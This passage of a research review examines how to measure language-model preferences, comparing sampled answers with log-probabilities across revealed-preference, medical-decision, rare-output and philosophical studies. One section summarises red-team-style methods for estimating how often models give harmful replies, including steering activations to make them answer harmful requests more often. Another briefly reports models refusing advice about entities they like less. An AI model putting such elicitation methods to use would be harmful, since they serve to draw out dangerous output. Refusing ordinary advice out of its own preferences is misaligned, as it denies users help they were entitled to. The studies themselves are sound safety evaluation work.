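It is unclear how the D-models keep their lists near the target. Gu and colleagues tested whether a number that had come up too rarely gained probability at the next step. They found correlations below 0.1 and suggest that these models plan the list as a whole, though they leave that for later work. Their test measures only the change from one step to the next. In a D-model, that change depends mostly on which number is due, so the test could miss a slower correction.

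### Making models do what they choose

Several studies from 2026 measure preference by what models do, or at least by what they choose in a concrete situation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier work asked models to choose between outcomes that never happened. They had twenty models from ten providers choose one of two tasks, name the choice on the first line and then do the task. They sampled every choice at temperature 1 and didn't use log-probabilities.

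In the first experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. In the second, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 in ten categories. In the third, they chose between two professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, and the researchers stopped them without warning after 300 tokens.

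To turn the choices into scores, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax for two options with an extra term for position:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \alpha)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a task's score and $\alpha$ is the effect of the position in which task $i$ appears. The scores are reported on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of the time.

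The best- and worst-liked categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart. Nearly every model liked "leisure" questions best, which the researchers had written by working backwards from what models produce when told to write whatever they want. Questions scored 310 points lower when the asker wouldn't welcome the honest answer, so a model would pick one about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question. With output length held equal, models also chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models, clearly among the nine that always reason (correlation 0.83) and less certainly among the nine that didn't (0.58, not statistically significant).

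Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task makes the choice real, as real payoffs do in experiments with people. That holds only if the coming work affects the choice. The tedium result is decent evidence that it does, because the models' choices varied with the amount and kind of work that would follow. The leisure result is harder to interpret because a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so polish may explain part of the effect.

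Position affected the models' choices here too. On the questions, six of the twenty models favoured one position by at least 200 points, enough to choose the option in that position about 76% of the time when they liked both options equally. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from the scores, but their finding that more capable models choose more consistently between GDPval tasks mostly disappeared when they left out the strongly biased models.

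The models that reason first write the letter on the first line after a sampled reasoning trace. Their win rates therefore estimate answer probabilities averaged over possible traces, which no single log-probability could replace. For the other models, one could read the choice from the logits. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) did this in one test, which took the choice from the first token's probabilities but still required the model to perform what it chose.

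Mahajan and colleagues compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the ones they act on in a story. They asked each model to choose between two values at a time from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflicted. They used greedy decoding, and another language model sorted the answers. The choices in the dilemmas are revealed preferences in a weaker sense than those in Wang and colleagues' study, because nothing happens to the model or anyone else after it answers.

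How well the two rankings agreed depended on which answers the researchers allowed. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers. When models could also decline to pick a side in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice had evidently made a lot of indifference look like preference. The log-probabilities of the two options might have shown which choices were nearly tied.

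### Working out costs from medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from decisions under uncertainty. They gave four models descriptions of patients in four medical domains (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants). For each patient, the models stated the probability of a condition and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

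The method assumes that a model tries to keep its expected cost low. Let $p$ be the stated probability of illness. Diagnosing illness costs $c_{FP}$ if the patient is healthy, ruling it out costs $c_{FN}$ if the patient is ill, and deferring always costs $c_{\text{defer}}$. The expected costs are then

$$c_{FP}(1-p), \qquad c_{FN}\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\text{defer}}.$$

With costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, for example, the model should rule out illness below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues instead inferred the costs from the model's decisions, using the same Gumbel shocks and softmax formula as random utility theory. They could recover only the ratios between costs, for the same reason as with logits and temperature.

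In the portfolio experiment, the shocks represented only the sampler's randomness. Yamin and colleagues had only the models' generated answers to work with, so their noise term covers everything the three costs don't explain, including the sampler's randomness. They also took the models' beliefs from stated percentages, as Wagner and Abend recommend, rather than from token probabilities.

They then checked how many of each model's decisions were the best ones according to the inferred costs, and according to the costs the model itself reported:

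| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities badly. The comparison slightly favors the inferred penalties, because the researchers had fitted them to the decisions they were meant to match. Some of the consistency was also easy to achieve, because in some domains the models deferred almost every time. A low penalty for deferring explains that perfectly but doesn't show how the models weigh a missed illness against a false alarm.

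The inferred costs also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the correct probability of illness, they expected to change only the models' beliefs. But the models also deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26 when the predictions held the costs fixed and 0.75 when they used the new costs. So a cost ratio estimated this way describes what a model does with one kind of prompt.

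### Do the choices predict later behaviour?

If a ranking of options describes a disposition, it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with 72 entities that could receive donations. The researchers asked five leading models which entity they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, repeating each comparison five times at temperature 1 with minimal reasoning. They then looked for signs of these preferences in separate conversations.

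When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. But asking which entity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, so this shows only that the preferences carry over to a similar question.

The models' preferences had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they liked, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most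 preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same link in open-ended writing, where effort can affect the result more. They fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. In each pair of prompts, one outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking and the other near the bottom. Judges that couldn't see the promises preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

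The models could do better work and the judges could notice it, since outputs written with an added plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Attaching a harmful outcome lowered the win rate to 40.5%. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of choices isn't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate the model.

Reading log-probabilities wouldn't have closed this gap between the models' choices and their work. The rankings already predicted new choices of the same kind almost perfectly, so sampling noise can't be why they failed to predict the quality of the writing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in economic games. Preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions mispredicted the outcomes of their choices in the final round, most consistently how much money the model itself would receive.

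Other results suggest that some preferences do affect behavior in longer tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models keep trying to send a donation and counted their attempts over whole runs of up to 300 turns. How long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Developers train models to give every user good work, which may explain why persistence varied when the quality of writing didn't. Slama and colleagues offer this training as one possible reason for the small effects they found.

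There is also evidence of a common cause inside the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear predictor on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to estimate how much each model favoured a task. The predictor worked on new topics, and altering the activity along the direction it had found had a large effect on which task the model completed. That direction influences both the probabilities and the samples, so it is a third place to look for a preference. So far the evidence covers choices between tasks, not how hard a model works on them.

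### Does sampling only estimate what the network has fixed?

People who favour log-probabilities can accept most of this. Every term in the sum for the marginal is a product of probabilities that the network computes. The weights, the prompt and the decoding rule fix the model's probability of answering A, which is 60.2% in the first example, and researchers sample only to estimate it.

This reply is correct, but it supports a different claim from Shkolnikov's. He reads the preference from the order of the logits in a particular state before the answer. In the example, A is far ahead at the end of one path and far behind at the end of the other. The marginal averages the answer probabilities over all the states the model might reach, weighted by how often a particular sampler would reach each one. Someone who relies on the marginal therefore accepts that the preference is about what the network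 and the sampler tend to produce together, which is close to what people who favour samples had said.

For agents, even the network and the sampler aren't enough. If $h_t$ is everything in the context at step $t$, $y_t$ what the model writes and $o_t$ what comes back from a tool or a user, the probability of a whole run is

$$\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_t \mid h_t, y_t),$$

where $E$ describes the environment. Consider an agent that handles refunds. It looks up the order 90% of the time and never pays without doing so. If it finds the order, it pays with a probability of 95%, and otherwise with 10%. At a company whose database returns 90% of orders, the agent pays about 78% of customers. At one whose database returns half of them, it pays about 47%. The weights and settings are the same at both companies, and so is the agent's response to each result. A researcher who counts refunds at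 either one will learn how often this agent pays there, and will have to separate the agent's part from the database's before calling the figure a preference.

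## How accurately, and at what cost, can each be measured?

A researcher who counts refunds has to decide how many conversations to run. If the runs are independent and the agent pays with probability $p$, the share of customers paid in $n$ runs has a typical error, called the standard error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same as for repeated draws of a token. For a probability of 0.3 and 100 runs, this is about 4.6 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. A hundred runs at each company are plenty to distinguish a payment rate of 78% from one of 47%, but too few to show which option leads in a near tie. If a model splits 51–49 between two options, the leading option is only one point above an even split, and the standard error falls to half a point only after 10,000 samples.

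Rare outputs are much harder to measure. When $p$ is small, the error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a probability of 0.0001 needs about a million samples for a relative error of 10%. With only 1,000 samples, such an output will not appear about nine times out of ten. Its absence still gives an upper limit, because if the probability were above 0.3%, the chance of not seeing the output in 1,000 samples would be below 5%.

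Reading the probability of a one-token answer from the logits avoids this problem, because one pass measures a probability of 0.0001 as exactly as one of 0.3, up to rounding. One pass can also score any given string. A researcher who has saved the logits could draw a million tokens from them with little computation, but the draws would add no information. Sampling becomes expensive when every sample is a long reply, or when a company returns only text. Buchanan and Foster took 20 draws per menu and order from the proprietary models they tested, so a single share could be off by 11 percentage points, though they pooled many menus to estimate risk attitudes.

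### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Log-probabilities don't remove the need for sampling when a question covers many inputs or many possible replies. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often small models would rank a particular token first when given random input, such as a jumble of tokens from Python code. They used greedy decoding, so only the input was random. The tokens they chose ranked first at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. They measured these rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

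One family of methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the token more often, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, $q(x)$ its new probability and $M(x)$ the model's output, then the probability of token $t$ is

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

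where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. A successful input that is 1,000 times as common under $q$ counts as a thousandth of a success.

The other family of methods, *activation extrapolation*, records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs rather than searching for inputs that produce the token. It fits a distribution to that activity and works out how often activity drawn from the distribution would make the token the most likely output. The better of the two versions splits each recording into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across recordings, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

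Importance sampling was more accurate on average. The simpler version of extrapolation barely beat a constant guess, which is roughly equivalent to ordinary sampling here. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the output being measured. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that yields a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

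In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran into this problem on the same benchmark, where importance sampling often found no successful input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a researcher wouldn't have in practice. Without the adjustment, Parulekar and Liu's new activation-based method came first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method beat the new method because extrapolation tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on how serious it would be to miss a rare failure.

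Studies of preference more often have a fixed prompt and a rare *kind* of reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests, and compared one greedy reply to each request with 10,000 samples at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
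|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, Qwen looked safer. These counts are very sensitive to errors by the program that judges the replies. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the program was more accurate than that, wrongly flagging at most about one safe reply in 50,000 if its errors were spread evenly.

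Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then applying importance sampling. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. It will appear about 100 times in 500 samples, and each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million samples to match that. The actual reduction was smaller, a factor of 10 to 20, partly because harmful replies take many forms with different weights.

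This method uses both sampling, to find harmful replies, and log-probabilities under the two models, to calculate the weights. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to another.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model. They generate many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy partial replies that seem to be heading for the rare outcome and drop some of the others. The copies split the original's weight, so a partial reply with a hundredth of the total weight might become ten with a thousandth each. The estimate is correct on average whichever partial replies the researcher copies, but a poor choice makes it noisier.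 The researcher still needs access to the model's internal activity, which guides the copying.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a more exact measurement can be less relevant. The team, mostly from Anthropic, wanted to predict how likely the most dangerous of many queries would be to draw harmful chemical or biological instructions from a model. One pass through the model gives the exact probability of one particular sentence of instructions, but leaves out the same instructions in a different word order. Sampling covers every version but takes much more computation. The team relied mainly on log-probabilities and checked the approach with samples.

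The forecasts rely on a pattern in the worst queries, meaning those most likely to produce the output being measured. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the output's log-probability on the worst query by roughly the same factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and the log-probability is −20 on the worst of 100 queries. It should then be −10 on the worst of 1,000 and −5 on the worst of 10,000, which raises the output's probability from about two in a billion to 0.7%. One sampled reply to each of the first 100 queries would almost certainly not have included the output.

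Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst query's probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller check, they sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble earlier ones, which would not hold if people adapted their attacks to the model.

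### What companies let researchers read

Complete logits are available only to people who can run the model themselves. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues' *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether models can identify the moral of a fable, reports a limit of 20 for GPT-4o and no log-probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two reasoning models. According to *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini doesn't support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

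No token missing from a list of the 20 most probable can be more probable than the twentieth. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.05%, a researcher can rule out a strong tendency to give any unlisted answer, but can't tell which of two unlisted answers is more probable.

OpenAI's reasoning models have returned no log-probabilities since o1-preview, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 can answer with or without reasoning, but OpenAI accepts requests for their log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Even then, access has been unreliable. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, which runs to March 2026, got five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but a server error from GPT-5.2 when they asked for more than one. GPT-5.4 had the same fault at first, but later returned 20. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports getting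 an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format, which is a problem for forced-choice tests.

According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, users can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, researchers can't get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

These restrictions affect samples too. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also reject requests that set temperature or top-p. One developer in the GPT-5.2 thread suspects that OpenAI fixes top-p at 0.98, the only value its interface used to accept. If so, a token with a probability of 0.001 might never appear, however many samples a researcher draws.

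The log-probabilities that companies return usually vary slightly between identical requests, for reasons such as the mixing of users' requests that Hydari and Iqbal describe. Even so, one reading can be as accurate as an estimate from many samples. Suppose the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a probability of 0.3, one reading is off by about 2.1 percentage points, which matches the accuracy of roughly 480 samples. At 0.0001, the same variation gives a relative error of 10%, which would take a million samples to match. Averaging several readings reduces the error further, unless the company changes the model in between.

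When a company stops returning log-probabilities, researchers lose a way to measure the model's preferences, but the preferences don't change. The precision of logits also doesn't make them the real preference, because researchers can read the probability that a reply begins with "The" just as precisely, and nobody would call that a preference.

### The same questions, measured both ways

Marcuzzo and colleagues compared the two measurements on 100 fables, each with five possible morals labelled by letter. They ran two models at temperature 1 and scored both the sampled letter and the letter with the highest log-probability. Llama 3.3 70B got 70.0% right by the sampled letter and 71.0% by log-probability. GPT-4o got 83.0% and 81.5%, respectively. The differences were no larger than the variation between runs, and the researchers concluded that either method is valid.

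As with first tokens and written answers, the two methods can give equal totals but disagree on single questions. Suppose a model splits 60–40 between a right and a wrong answer on every question, with the right one ahead on half of them. Both methods give an accuracy of 50%, but the sampled answer differs from the top-ranked one 40% of the time. The two methods probably didn't disagree this often on the fables. If Llama's top answers had led by only 60–40, its sampled score would have been at most about 54%, so most of them must have had much higher probabilities. Preference tests include more near ties and have no correct answers to add up, so the two methods need to be compared question by question.

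Changing the form of the answer can affect the result far more than switching between samples and log-probabilities. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, out of 300 airports. When asked to name one airport, it named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 draws at temperature 0.2, and in 97% of draws at temperature 1, with Chicago Midway in the rest. When asked to write out a probability for each destination, it covered about 35 airports. Huang and colleagues estimated that scoring every airport code from the logits would take 300 to 900 passes, which they considered too much computation for a study of that size. But for this one question, it would have taken at most a few times as much computation as the 300 draws, and would have given a probability for each of the 298 airports that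 were never drawn.

Their stability results mostly concern the written-out distributions, which were fairly stable within a model. Rewording the prompt or reordering the airports changed the summary measures by about 10% on average. Greedy decoding reduced the number of destinations only from 32 to 27, because most of the spread was in the written answer rather than from the sampler. Results varied much more between models. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama had the same favourite destination for only 30% of traveller profiles.

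Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. Judging by their figures, the response format may matter more than either. They measure the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). The single choices and the written-out probabilities for Indianapolis differed by 0.42 to 0.44, while Llama models of different sizes differed by 0.17 to 0.33 when compared in a single context.

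A smaller experiment posted on a forum found a similar effect in choices between tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared twelve tasks, once in free text and once in a format that forced a choice. Both formats rated the same tasks above "do nothing" and the same tasks below it, but some ratings differed substantially in size. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little data for rating them.

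### What a study should report

Suppose a study asks a model to choose A or B 200 times at temperature 0.7, and gets 120 As, 60 Bs and 20 refusals. It could report that the model prefers A by 67% to 33%. With the counts, a reader can work out that the standard error is about 3.5 points, and that A's share is 60% if refusals count as answers. With the temperature, the reader can also estimate the computed probabilities. For one-token answers without truncation or reasoning,

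$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = T \ln\frac{f_A}{f_B},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the observed frequencies and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the probabilities at temperature 1. Here the odds of 2 to 1 become $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.62 to 1, so A's share at temperature 1 is about 62%. If truncation removed B, the formula can't recover it, so the report should give every sampler setting, including top-p.

A study that reads log-probabilities should report the total probability of the valid answers, since a low total would show first-token problems that rescaling hides. The study should also report the exact model version, the date, and how many times it repeated each reading.

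Researchers using either method need to report the full prompt, including the order of the options and any words placed at the start of the reply. If a judge sorted the replies, they also need to report its error rate. For models that reason first, they need to state whether they took the log-probabilities before or after the reasoning, and over how many trajectories. Results for each question are worth publishing alongside the totals.

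## What do theories of preference count as the real disposition?

Two researchers can agree on all of these details and still disagree about what the model prefers. Suppose a model has a 73% probability of picking task A over task B, but picks B the only time anyone runs it. Its preference might be the 73% probability, its record of choices, or some state inside the network that produces both. The answer depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

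### Inner states or summaries of choices?

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) contrasts mentalists, who think preferences are real mental states that cause people's choices, with behaviourists, who think a preference is only a convenient description of a pattern in those choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states, although most economists didn't follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

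A behaviourist can use log-probabilities as well as samples, even though log-probabilities come from inside the network and so may seem to belong with mentalism. In one version of behaviourism that Dietrich and List describe, to attribute a mental state to someone is to say what they might do in particular situations. A log-probability describes a language model in this way, because it gives the rate at which plain sampling would produce an answer, even if nobody ever samples. Only a behaviourist who counts nothing but actual choices has to rely on samples alone.

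Mentalists have no special reason to identify preferences with logits. Dietrich and List defend mentalism but warn against confusing the mind with the brain. They imagine a cat that walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Someone could try to explain this by tracing the nerve signals from the cat's nose to its legs, or could say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler, and it also predicts that the cat will go to the living room if the smell comes from there.

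A logit is more like a nerve signal than a mental state. It belongs to one token in one context, and it reflects the model's bias towards an answer letter and its reaction to the wording, as well as whatever the model favours. If a model has a preference in the mentalist sense, that preference should be a state that explains the logits across many different prompts. Logits, like samples, are then evidence of the preference.

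Even exact log-probabilities may not explain a choice. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when only the medium and small ones are left. No fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, hoping for approval, or ranking combinations of apples and situations. Suppose a language model makes the same two choices 95% of the time. It may have learned politeness, or it may just pick the second-largest item on any list. The logits would give an exact figure instead of an estimate, but it would fit both explanations. Asking the model to choose between three sizes of debt would better distinguish the two.

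Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, and the best theories of human choice require preferences. The argument is harder to apply to language models, because anyone with the weights can predict a model's probabilities exactly by running it, without mentioning preferences. That calculation doesn't show which changes to the prompt would matter, so a theory with preferences could still be useful, but it has to predict new kinds of behaviour. Results so far are mixed. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings predicted new choices well but not the quality of the models' writing.

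Mentalists and behaviourists may also disagree less than they seem to. Many mentalists are *functionalists*, who identify a mental state by the role it plays between what a system takes in and what it does. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that functionalist claims amount to claims about dispositions to turn inputs into outputs, unless functionalists restrict what counts as a cognitive variable. If so, a functionalist and a behaviourist who study a language model will both describe how its answer probabilities depend on its prompts.

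### The same choice from opposite preferences

In *Preferences*, Guala argues against both camps that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs. For example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so an observer can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believes.

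Log-probabilities have this problem as much as samples do. Suppose two models choose which of two charities should get a donation, and each model's log-odds of choosing charity A equal A's expected value minus B's. The first model values a donation to A at 1 and to B at 2, but assigns only a 25% chance that B can use the money, so B's expected value is 0.5. The second values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and assigns no chance that either will be unable to use the money. Both choose A with 62% probability. If a researcher added to the prompt that B can certainly use the money, the first model would choose B with 73% probability, while the second would still choose A with 62% probability.

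For Guala, the disposition covers what the model would choose under different beliefs, so a researcher has to vary the beliefs to find it. He also thinks that very different mechanisms can produce the same preference, in a person or in a committee. On his account, a language model doesn't need human psychology to have preferences, and it doesn't need to store them in one place.

### Unstable behaviour and Chalmers's quasi-desires

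*Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this summary from Goldstein and Lederman. An interpretationist asks which set of attitudes best fits the system's behaviour as a whole, so no single probability or answer is enough to show what the system prefers.

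Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention the time of day. It may slightly favour tea at all hours, or it may strongly favour coffee in the morning and tea later on. Both readings fit the 60% and differ only in what they predict for prompts that mention the time. An interpretationist can test those predictions with samples or log-probabilities, and has no reason to prefer either except accuracy and cost.

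Interpretationism has more trouble with models whose choices change with the wording or order of the options. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. In the 2024 preprint, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. The preprint concludes that models' behavior in games is suggestive but not decisive.

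In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether models have real desires and gives them "quasi-desires" instead. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term handy and suggests that Claude quasi-desires to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. But Congdon notes that Chalmers offers the term as a definition, not as a discovery about models.

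Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough to interpret a model, in reply to the objection that models are too inconsistent to interpret at all. A model can have many quasi-desires and lack them in the areas where its behaviour is inconsistent. In the portfolio experiment, for example, Gemma 4 31B's aversion to risk hardly changed across three wordings, so it is reasonable to attribute to it a quasi-desire to avoid risk in choices of that kind. Llama 3.1 8B's aversion almost vanished in one wording, so it seems to lack a stable one. A forum commenter objected to Chalmers's proposal that people will rely on the consistent core and then extrapolate beyond it, where models behave in ways that no human believer would. That is a good reason to test each area separately, but it doesn't show that the core is missing.

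### A die's tendency to land on six

All these accounts let a preference be a disposition, but the usual examples of dispositions don't involve chance. Salt, for instance, always dissolves in enough water. A loaded die with a 25% chance of landing on six also has a disposition, and a single roll of two wouldn't show that we were wrong about those odds.

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that such probabilities are *propensities*, real tendencies of a physical set-up to produce certain results. He wanted to explain why a probability isn't just a frequency. If two or three throws of a fair die are mixed into a very long series of throws with the loaded die, sixes make up about a quarter of the whole series. But the chance of a six on each fair throw is still one in six, because it depends on the conditions of that throw and not on the series. Similarly, a frequency pooled across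 differently worded prompts can mislead about the probability of an answer to any one of them.

A propensity is a tendency to produce outcomes, and we can't say what it is without mentioning them, but it is distinct from any finite number of them. A model that gives B a probability of 27% would produce B ten times in a row about twice in a million attempts, and even then its tendency at the start of each draw would be unchanged. The model's distribution is likewise a disposition to produce samples. It exists before any sample is drawn, as people who favour log-probabilities rightly say, but those who favour samples are also right that it is about samples.

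Philosophers who accept propensities disagree about what displays one, and their disagreement resembles the one about language models. Popper connected propensities with the results a set-up produces. Hugh Mellor argued in 1971 that the chances themselves display a die's disposition, so the die displays it on every throw, whichever face comes up. On Mellor's view, a model with a 73% tendency towards A displays that tendency just as fully when it answers B as when it answers A.

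A die contains no list of chances, but a language model's network computes a probability for every token, and the sampler uses those probabilities to choose one. This difference helps Mellor's side, because the probabilities help cause the answer as well as describing how likely it was. However, they are the chances of producing A or B only because the sampler uses them in the normal way. If a program swapped the two options' probabilities before sampling, the network would still compute 73% for A, but the system would produce A 27% of the time.

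Popper attributed propensities to the whole experimental arrangement, which for a language model would include the sampler and the prompt. His theory doesn't specify which arrangement matters for finding out what the model prefers, and it doesn't distinguish preferences from other tendencies. A loaded die, for example, tends to land on six but has no preference for six. On Guala's account, this is because the die has no beliefs that could change how it lands.

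### Is a random draw a choice?

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, ICML 2026) argues that language models aren't morally responsible for what they produce. Keshet says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and have mental states that mean something to it. For example, when a person sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for that person. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's outputs.

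He supports this by pointing to sampling, where "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Drawing an answer at random doesn't involve weighing the options or endorsing one, though getting different answers to the same prompt may look like a choice among alternatives.

He is right about the draw itself, since the random number that selects the token doesn't depend on anything in the prompt. But his argument would apply equally to greedy decoding, which involves no chance, so it doesn't support reading preferences from log-probabilities instead. If a network's states mean nothing to it, neither its scores nor its samples express a preference.

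Keshet also writes that "sampling is not used during training". This is true of training on text but false of reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model has drawn. In the simplest version, with rewards $r_i$ for one-token answers, the average change in each logit is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j.$$

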